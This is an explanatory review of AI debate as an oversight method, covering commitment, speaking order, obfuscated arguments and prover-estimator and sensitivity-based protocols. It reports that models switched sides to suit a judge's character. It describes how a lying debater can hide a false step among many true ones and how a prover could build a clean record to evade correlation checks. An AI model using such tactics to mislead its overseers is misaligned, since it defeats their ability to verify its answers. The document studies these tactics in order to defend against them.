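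Unlike the lies in the digit game, most of the wrong answers in these open roles are probably mistakes, since the model gave them when simply asked the question. Judges in consultancy did worse when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the researchers had assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a strong model's mistakes fall on unusually difficult questions. Committing an AI to its own answer therefore leaves an overseer with fewer false answers to deal with, but the remaining ones are the most convincing.

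Kenton and colleagues' version of open debate also forced the second debater to disagree even when the first was right. The original proposal let both debaters defend the same answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely, which might improve judge accuracy further.

### Choosing the side the judge prefers

An AI that picks its own answer may pick the one it expects to win with. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using questions with no agreed right answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

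The researchers first asked four models each question five times and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Next, they told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described the judge's character, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description to clash with the model's earlier answer. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes.

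All four models rarely switched sides without a description of the judge and switched much more often with one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where no opponent argues back, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

When an AI freely picks a side, its choice can therefore reflect its view of the judge more than its view of the question. The models weren't necessarily being devious, since they were instructed to win. But training a model on a judge's verdicts also gives it the objective of winning. Kenton and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the model's answer to a question that didn't mention a debate or a judge. An overseer could do the same by recording the AI's answer before describing the judge. This would probably work less well on a model that had learned the judge's preferences over thousands of training debates.

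Carro and colleagues also found that models won more often when they defended the side that matched their earlier answers. That is encouraging for debate, which depends on sincere arguments having an advantage, but the judge's own opinions may explain part of it. When debates on the same question used different models or swapped their sides, the verdicts of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still agreed about 85% of the time. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, a debater arguing sincerely would also have been arguing for the side the judge already favored.

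The advantage disappeared when a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without seeing the whole debate. It rated arguments against a model's earlier answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments for it. An overseer who rewards the best-written argument could therefore reward the less sincere one.

### Deciding what each side must say first

Turn order determines how much each debater must commit to before seeing the other's speech. In a sequential round, the second debater reads the first speech before replying. In a simultaneous round, neither debater sees the other's speech before writing their own, so the opening speeches commit both sides to an initial account of the evidence as well as to an answer.

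Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings to keep the first speaker from framing the whole debate and to make the dishonest debater invent a convincing story without being able to model it on the honest one. They then switched to sequential turns so that the speeches would answer each other and the judge could follow the argument. With people in every role, judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The team settled on this speaking order during pilot runs and didn't compare it with others in the main experiment, so nobody knows how much it contributed to the judges' accuracy.

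The order of moves can matter even when both debaters play perfectly and state only true facts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a model in which the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1. Two debaters announce their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing facts. The judge draws the correct conclusion from the facts it has seen, but it will consider only a limited number of them. Each debater tries to bring the judge's final belief closer to its own answer than to its opponent's.

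The second debater has an edge in this game because it can choose each fact in response to the previous one. Suppose two debaters argue about whether someone committed a burglary, and each can reveal one fact. The first reveals that the suspect had just bought a ladder. If the second is arguing for guilt, it can make the ladder look incriminating by adding that the burglar got in through an upstairs window. If it is arguing for innocence, it can explain the ladder by adding that the suspect was repairing a gutter that week. Mathematically, for any function φ, max_x min_y φ(x, y) is never greater than min_y max_x φ(x, y).

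Tossing a coin to decide who speaks first makes the debate fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. Suppose the judge ends up believing the answer is 0.3 if the debater arguing for a low number speaks second, and 0.8 if the one arguing for a high number does. Kovařík and Carey prove that with a random order, every answer from 0.3 to 0.8 is optimal. So if the truth is 0.7, a debater does just as well by answering 0.3. The problem goes away if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, because an honest debater can then prove its case whatever the other does.

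The choice between simultaneous and sequential turns sometimes makes little difference. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two, and no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. This may be because their debaters made little use of each other's speeches.

### Conflicting evidence on speaking order

Other studies have found large effects of speaking order, but in opposite directions. In Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, the second speaker won more often. Each pair of models debated 290 times, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more than the 145 or so debates expected with an unbiased judge.

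The second speaker had the last word, but the two speakers also got their sides differently. The opener defended the side it had chosen to suit a judge with a particular character, and the second speaker took the other. The real judge had no such character and was told to be objective, so openers may have spent many debates defending an unpopular position chosen for a different judge. The researchers reran each debate with the other model opening, and they argue that this rules out any effect of the assigned sides. But if both models choose the same side, the opener defends it in both runs, and the swap doesn't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of defending that side.

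Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that judges tended to side with the first speaker. Each of 369 people judged one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so on average they sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time.

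The format limited what the second speaker could gain by replying, because each side followed a plan drawn up in advance and neither could introduce new evidence in its rebuttal. The first speaker introduced the case to judges who had never read the story. But the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. The results would be the same if speaking order had no effect and the innocent suspects in the second pair looked guiltier. Running each story in both orders would settle this, while recruiting more judges would not.

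That experiment mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks, such as jargon or extra length, could influence people's verdicts. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. Both sides had committed to a suspect from the start, so style can evidently still sway verdicts a good deal when debaters' answers are fixed.

The third result comes from *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), which had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then took a majority vote. When the two sides started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, it adopted the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group was also more accurate when the stronger model spoke first (68.8% compared with 66.4%).

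Their groups had no outside judge and any model could change its answer, so the first speaker could win by persuading the others to switch. In a debate with fixed sides, the opponent can't switch, so only the judge can be persuaded. This difference alone could explain why Xu and colleagues and Carro and colleagues reached opposite results.

A further test fits that explanation. When the stronger model spoke last, instructing it to be less agreeable, a rough substitute for having it commit to an answer, raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. When the researchers also instructed the weaker models to be more agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose further but accuracy fell slightly, because the weaker models sometimes had something useful to add and the group lost it when they gave way too easily. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment that changed only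 where independently written opinions appeared in a model's input, and the later opinions had more influence. Reading order alone thus seems to favour whatever comes last, so the first-speaker effect may depend on later speakers building on what came before.

| Experiment | Who decides | Can speakers change sides? | Who benefits from the order | Possible complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Neural network | Only without commitment | Second player, by much less with commitment | Pixels instead of language |
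| Kenton and colleagues | Language model | No | No significant difference | Debaters may have made little use of each other's speeches |
| Carro and colleagues | Language model | No | Second speaker | Openers chose their side for a different kind of judge |
| Liu and colleagues | People | No | First speaker | Four stories, each with a fixed order |
| Xu and colleagues | Majority vote of the speakers | Yes | First speaker | Later speakers can adopt the first answer |

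These results give a practical reason to prefer simultaneous speeches, though they don't support a general rule that debaters should want to speak first or last. If neither speech depends on the other, the overseer can show the judge the same pair in both orders and discard any verdict that changes with the order. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of arguments in their simultaneous debates but couldn't in the sequential ones, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

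### How much debate helps weak judges

In an early test of AI debaters, Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, and judges did no better with debate than with consultancy. More recent models can do better under some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the stronger model in each pair debating and the weaker one judging. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters had no hidden evidence to reveal.

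In their protocol, one model proposes an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing before either makes a speech, and neither can switch sides afterwards. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

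Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. It raised the score by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. For a pair of Qwen3.5 models, the gain was 14.0 points with the researchers' main instructions to the judge and 7.3 with simpler ones. The other two pairs, one of which used OpenAI's open-weight models, showed no significant change. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 points.

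The successful pairs differed from the others in that the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pair of OpenAI models, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct consultancy verdicts the researchers reviewed, but in only 16–31% of the correct debate verdicts. When it had a critic's opinion to read, it tended to summarise that opinion instead of working through the problem. With only five pairs to compare, the researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis. They also note that the successful pairs tended to have more capable models.

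Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. The critic's freedom to agree probably matters, because the fact that the critic objects gives the judge information only if it could have agreed.

This fits the idea that an early, fixed position can help a judge, but the experiment didn't test commitment. No version let the critic change its mind, and nobody had trained the models to deceive the judge. Later speeches also helped so little that a rule restricting what debaters say in them would have had little to improve.

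### Testing commitment in language

A designer could test whether commitment helps in natural-language debates by running the same questions with and without it. Most of the experiments above can't be used for this unchanged, because they offer only two answers, so a lying debater has no other wrong answer to switch to.

The questions that Michael and colleagues used would be a good starting point. The original reading test gives four possible answers to each question, and they kept only the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Restoring all four would give the dishonest debater three wrong answers to choose from. In the version with commitment, it would name one before the honest debater opens. In the version without commitment, it could hint at several and settle on whichever looks best after seeing the honest debater's case, and it would win if the judge picked any wrong answer.

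The scoring has to be comparable as well, because a judge guessing at random would be right half of the time with two answers and a quarter of the time with four. To avoid this problem, the designer could follow Irving and colleagues' approach, running a separate committed debate for each of the three lies and counting a question as an honest win only if the honest debater beats all three. Each debate would need several repeats, since losing any one of the three by chance would otherwise count as a successful lie.

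The liar also has to be good at the version of the game it is playing. Tree search found strong moves for both versions of the digit game, but a language model may have learned habits that suit only one. A liar trained without commitment, for example, learns to stay vague and adapt. If it then has to name its answer at the start, it may lose only because the rules are unfamiliar. Commitment would look more effective than it is, and the apparent benefit would fade once the model had trained under the new rule. The designer should therefore train one liar for each version, with the same training budget, and compare how each does in the version it trained on. Testing each liar under the other's rules as well would show how much of any difference comes from unfamiliarity.

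Prompting a standard chatbot to lie is unlikely to be enough. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had all been trained partly to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. They suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful. When they had the model write four versions of each speech and submit the most persuasive, judge accuracy didn't change significantly. A liar trained against the judge's actual verdicts would be a harder test.

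The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If the honest debater wins 75% of questions without commitment and 85% with it, about 250 questions in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many. The honest debater should speak first in half of the debates in each version. This would also let the experimenters test whether commitment reduces the effect of speaking order in language as it did with pixels.

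## Committing to sub-claims when the argument is too large to check

An honest debater in the digit game could usually find pixels to disprove a lie once it knew what the lie was, but in a long argument even the honest debater may be unable to find the false step. A liar can then win even after committing to every step in advance.

### Recursive debate

Recursive debate splits long arguments into smaller claims, as in the debate about counting primes. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into sub-claims that together would establish it. Its opponent picks a sub-claim it thinks is false, and the prover breaks that one down too. They continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

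*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies the idea to software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer objects to a single step, a library call. The first AI cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

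If every claim splits into ten sub-claims and the debate goes down six levels, the judge checks only one of the million claims at the bottom. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with modest computing power could use such debates to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to need exponentially many steps. But the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always work out which sub-claim is false.

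### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics problems under rules like these, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument. Both sides know that such an argument contains an error, but neither can find it efficiently.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Standard tests quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a liar claims that it has no smaller prime factors, and supports this with two sub-claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above X. The liar chooses X so that a factor seems about equally likely on either side.

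The liar has now committed to both sub-claims. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but not which. If it could reliably pick a false one, it could factor the number, because about a thousand correct choices in a row would narrow the range to a single factor.

The liar can make the same complaint about the honest debater's argument. That argument consists of a test showing that RSA-2048 isn't prime and a proof that the test is reliable. The proof relies on a lemma and a demonstration that the lemma makes the test reliable. The liar says that one of these must be wrong but that it can't tell which. The judge sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a mistake somewhere. The judge will find no mistakes when checking steps in the honest argument, but will rarely find one in the dishonest argument either, because nearly all of its steps are correct.

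Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so the liar's failure to find one counts against the liar. The physics debates worried them more, because the dishonest arguments there looked like honest ones. They believe they could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them already had around 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater.

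They also give a recipe in formal logic that shows why the liar doesn't need to know where its own error is. To defend a false statement F, the liar picks any statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and it is equally likely to be either. The liar can split each of them in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

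Commitment helps little here because almost every check the liar might face would pass, even though it can't change any of its 1,024 claims.

### Writing the whole argument down

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that both debaters start by writing out a detailed argument in language the judge can follow. The honest debater could then quote any contradiction or unsupported statement in the liar's text. The reply was that this works, but only when the argument is short enough to write down in full. The original hope for debate was to verify conclusions whose full arguments nobody could write out.

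The restriction matters because experts often know more than they can spell out. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than the expert could answer with a written argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An expert's confidence may come from having seen many similar problems, and a model's may come from patterns in its training data.

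*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned the idea of writing everything down into a protocol with provable guarantees. The first debater writes out every step of its reasoning, predicting what a person would say wherever a step depends on human judgement. The opponent then points to one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because each step is simple enough to check on its own, so the opponent can go through them all.

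The name refers to two kinds of efficiency. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. A developer could train a model to draft contracts this way while showing human raters only a few sentences of each contract.

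For an ordinary computer program, the first debater can skip writing out every step. In a warm-up protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' slides, the debater states what the program's memory contains halfway through its run. The opponent then chooses which half to question, and the first debater states the memory contents at the midpoint of that half. About 20 rounds narrow a million-step run to one step. This resembles the RSA-2048 debate, except that here the opponent can run the program to find which half contains the error.

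Human judgement is less predictable than a program, since two people may answer the same question differently. Suppose an AI is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and has to exclude any study with clear methodological flaws. If experts would split 60 to 40 on each of ten borderline studies, an AI that could choose the answers might exclude only the ones that contradict its preferred conclusion, and no single exclusion would look unreasonable.

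The protocol prevents this by having the first debater commit to a probability before chance decides the answer. The debater says that a person would exclude the study with 60% probability, and the two debaters then generate a random number together. For instance, each could submit a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The fractional part of the sum is random as long as at least one of them chose randomly. If it is below 0.6, the first debater excludes the study and continues. The opponent can later challenge the 60% figure, and the judge tests it by asking people the question several times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have verified their main theorem for this noisy case in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

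The protocol still requires a complete argument that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this could be impractical. A model may solve a problem quickly with heuristics it learned in training, while an argument that people could follow might be as long as the training data. Suppose the model's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument has a million steps, but a recursive debate would need only about 2,000, because the model would expand only the step that the opponent challenges. But recursion brings back the obfuscation problem, because the opponent may not know which of the first 1,000 steps to challenge.

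### Committing to probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer asks the opponent to find the error. The opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the steps of each round:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator commits to a probability for each one.
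3. The prover picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That sub-claim becomes the current claim, and the next round begins. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the current claim is true.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is zero, as it would be if it had said "too high", so a prover that doesn't know which sub-claim is false can't expect to gain by disputing the estimates.

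The estimator can make each probability depend on whether the earlier sub-claims are true. If exactly one of ten sub-claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each has a 90% chance of being true. Multiplying these probabilities without conditioning on the earlier sub-claims would give a 35% chance that all ten are true, when the correct answer is zero.

#### Scoring the rounds

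The score compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim, p, with the probability implied by its new estimates for the sub-claims, m. On average, the prover's score in round k is

r^k × a × (m − p),

where a is 1 if the prover said that p was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces m, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimator's score is the prover's with the sign reversed. The reward ratio, r, is greater than 2, so each round is worth more than all the earlier ones combined.

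To see why later rounds need to count for more, suppose r is 10 and a dishonest estimator gives a true claim a 20% chance. The prover says this is too low. The estimator then gives the sub-claims probabilities that imply a 0% chance, and the prover loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. Next, the prover picks a true sub-claim that the estimator put at 10% and again says "too low". This time, the estimator gives accurate probabilities that imply 95%, so the prover gains 100 × 0.85 = 85 points. If the estimator had kept lying, it would have lost even more points from the judge's verdict in the last round.

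In the full protocol, the prover also gets a small opening reward if a coin weighted by the estimator's first probability lands on the prover's answer. This lets an honest prover score above zero against an estimator that is right from the start.

#### Why arguments have to be stable

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't add up to a large error in the main claim. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing every sub-claim's probability by less than ε changes the main claim's probability by less than ρε, where ρ is less than 1. For example, with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, an estimator that lowers the probability of each true sub-claim by less than 10 percentage points lowers the main claim's probability by less than 5.

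A claim supported by a majority vote of three pieces of evidence meets this standard. If all three are true and the estimator gives each an independent 90% chance, the implied chance that the majority is right is still 97%. A proof with 100 essential steps doesn't meet it, because an estimator could give each correct step an independent 99% chance, which implies only a 37% chance that the whole proof is correct. The estimator would cast doubt on a true theorem while being off by only one percentage point on each step, so the prover would have only tiny errors to point out.

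If the argument isn't stable, an honest estimator can still beat a lying prover by giving low probabilities to sub-claims it can't assess. But an honest prover with an unstable argument may also lose, even though it is right. This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

#### Who leads and who follows

The guarantees describe a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads, meaning that its strategy is set first and the estimator adapts to it. This order applies across training, even though the estimator commits first within each round. The prover's strategy must be fixed first because the proof constructs a good estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself. In practice, a developer would update the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

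If stable arguments exist and the prover can answer the sub-claims, its answers at this equilibrium are right more than 1 − 4ε of the time (96% if ε is 0.01). The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the prover may still be wrong about any particular one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also points out that the prover's average score would fall below a known threshold if it couldn't support its answers properly, so developers could see that training had failed.

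The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 4^q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. That factor is about a million for ten sub-claims and a trillion for twenty. The proof therefore covers only arguments that split into a small, fixed number of parts.

### Committing to truth values

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a random draw. Both sides first agree on a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims, such as a majority vote. The prover then breaks its claim into sub-claims and commits to calling each one true or false. It loses if the combined answer contradicts its claim. Otherwise, the opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover also loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. In the last round, a human judge checks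 the sub-claim.

Suppose an AI claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and it and its opponent have agreed to accept this if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 60 papers, and the AI says that 40 qualify. If the main claim is false, at most 30 really do, so the AI must be lying about at least 10 of its 40. An opponent that picks one of the 40 at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a lie, even if it knows nothing about which papers are bad.

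Now suppose there are 99 papers and the prover says that 50 qualify. If it lied about just one, there would be no majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would find the lie only 2% of the time. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new protocol, the opponent can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and the prover loses without anyone checking a paper.

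#### Measuring sensitivity

The protocol measures sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing the prover's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. The opponent gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition.

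In the example with 60 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 10 of the 40 papers that the prover called supportive, so a weight of 1/10 on each of the 40 is enough, for a total of 4. In the example with 99 papers, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50.

The opponent picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's main claim is false, the sub-claims it lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, so if the total weight of all sub-claims is at most ρ, the opponent picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. Before the debate, the overseer sets the highest ρ it will accept.

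#### Several levels of sub-claims

Defending a lie at one level requires further lies at the next. With d levels, the opponent follows a chain of lies to the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64 per run. The chance of missing the lie in all of n runs is then at most (63/64)^n, which falls below 5% after about 190 runs. Checking every claim at the bottom of a three-level tree with 60 sub-claims per claim would take 216,000 human judgements, whereas each run needs at most one.

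| What the prover says at each level | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run of three levels | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1.98 | 1 in 8 | 22 |
| 40 of 60 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1 in 64 | 190 |
| All 10 steps of a proof are correct, and all are needed | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
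| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 |

If the overseer sets a low limit on ρ, lies take little work to catch, but an honest prover can't win when the literature is split 50 to 49. Li and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgement, because people should distrust a conclusion that a single piece of evidence could overturn.

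The calculation also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest prover would fail at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time. An overseer would therefore have to ask several people about every failed claim before concluding that the prover had lied.

#### What the new protocol improves

Li and colleagues prove that their protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees, which hold for every question rather than only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that each does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, because neither side has to adapt to its opponent.

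They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for judgements without using any knowledge of how people reach them. With ρ = 4 and three levels, any checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements, compared with about 190 runs here.

The protocols differ most in what they demand of an honest opponent:

| Protocol | What one side commits to | Choice made afterwards | What the honest opponent must do |
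|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | The prover's answer to each sub-claim | The opponent picks a sub-claim | Find a false sub-claim |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The first debater's full argument, with a probability for each human judgement | Shared randomness fixes each answer, then the opponent picks a step | Check every step |
| Prover-estimator debate | The estimator's probability for each sub-claim | The prover picks a sub-claim and a direction of error | Give probabilities that the prover can't improve on |
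| Li and colleagues | The prover's true-or-false answer to each sub-claim | The opponent objects or picks a sub-claim at random | Calculate how sensitive the conclusion is |

### Do stable arguments exist in practice?

Barnes praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. An overseer could always stop liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was how to stop them without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the examples from 2020. The stability condition rules out any argument in which small errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct.

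Barnes thinks the problem might still be manageable, because obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct in practice, or because most of what a model has learned may have a compact, stable argument. The debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thinks counterexamples to the second possibility are easy to find, and cites Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. Such a model might translate a sentence correctly without having any short argument that would convince someone who doesn't speak the language.

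Irving agreed with this assessment and said the next step was to run more experiments with people and build datasets designed to expose obfuscation. Irving thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who also replied, thought the result should change more minds than Barnes suggested, because many people who knew about obfuscated arguments may not have realised that they threaten only an honest prover's ability to win. Pfau proposed testing whether stable arguments exist by having models debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. This test is useful partly because it isn't clear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

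#### Evidence that fails together

The main known way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Suppose each piece is wrong 5% of the time. With 11 independent pieces, the majority is wrong about six times in a million. But if all the pieces rely on the same dataset and are wrong whenever it is, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, however many such pieces the prover adds.

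The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that checking pieces of evidence one at a time can't reveal whether their errors are correlated, because each piece has an error rate of 5% either way. Even a weak correlation limits what a vote can achieve. If the correlation is 0.01, any number of pieces is worth at most 100 independent ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* had already acknowledged that the protocol doesn't check for independence. It says the judge would have to establish independence another way, perhaps through a further debate about how the pieces of evidence relate. The forum post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover and refusing to trust the vote when the correlation is too high. A dishonest prover could get around this by building up a clean record first.

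Li and colleagues' protocol has a similar weakness in the rule that both sides agree on. Picking papers at random tests whether most of them are sound and support the claim, but not whether a majority of papers is good evidence. If all 40 papers share a flaw, any random pick will expose it as long as the judge can recognise it. Otherwise, the prover passes every run with a wrong conclusion.

#### Opponents of unequal ability

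The proofs for prover-estimator debate also assume that the two AIs know roughly the same things. When asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving said the setting assumes two copies of the same model, or similar ones. A much stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator couldn't counter.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. They propose proofs in which a single AI convinces the overseer without an opponent. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method requires everyone to fix the whole computation at the start, and it also requires either that the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements or that those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Tolerating such errors is a special case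 of low sensitivity, so removing the opponent doesn't make fragile arguments any easier to verify.

### What researchers have tried with models

The guarantees above are theorems about idealised debaters. Honesty is rewarded under the stated assumptions, but the theorems don't show that training a language model would find the honest strategy. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried such training for prover-estimator debate and saw no clear learning.

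The experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long passages and started with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards. Larger language models stood in for the human judge. The estimator trained in every iteration and the prover in every fifth because, according to the theory, the estimator should adapt faster. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better.

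A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests one reason. The prover's sub-claims became less relevant to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. When sub-claims have little to do with the main claim, an accurate verdict on one of them doesn't help determine the answer.

Guan and Hou don't regard their results as a refutation. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training, and say it isn't just a matter of scale. But they also list small models, short debates and noisy verdicts as limitations, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from those of a deeper problem. They trained the estimator to make accurate predictions directly, not to win under the protocol's scoring, so they tested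 only part of the design. They also didn't plant any hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol resists obfuscation. They recommend first training the estimator on a fixed set of clear sub-claims, and testing obfuscation only once that works.

Li and colleagues' paper is entirely theoretical, but their protocol may be easier to test because the opponent only has to do a calculation and make a random draw, and the theorem gives a specific detection rate to compare with the results. An experimenter could train a model to defend false claims through three levels of sub-claims, with ρ limited to 4, and count how often it gets caught. If the rate were clearly below 1 in 64, either the judge was accepting false claims at the bottom level or the agreed rule didn't correctly connect the sub-claims to the conclusion. People could find out which by checking every claim in a few of the smaller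 trees.

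## Sealing forecasts before the outcome is known

When an argument is too long for an overseer to check, the overseer can sometimes ask the AI for a prediction and compare it with the outcome. If an AI predicts that a new alloy will crack within a thousand hours, a laboratory can test the alloy without following the AI's reasoning. This works only if the AI makes the prediction before anyone knows the result, and if the overseer counts its failures as well as its successes.

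### Why tests on past events can mislead

Waiting for outcomes can take months or years, so researchers often use backtests. They give a model only information from before some past date and ask it about events since then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into such a test.

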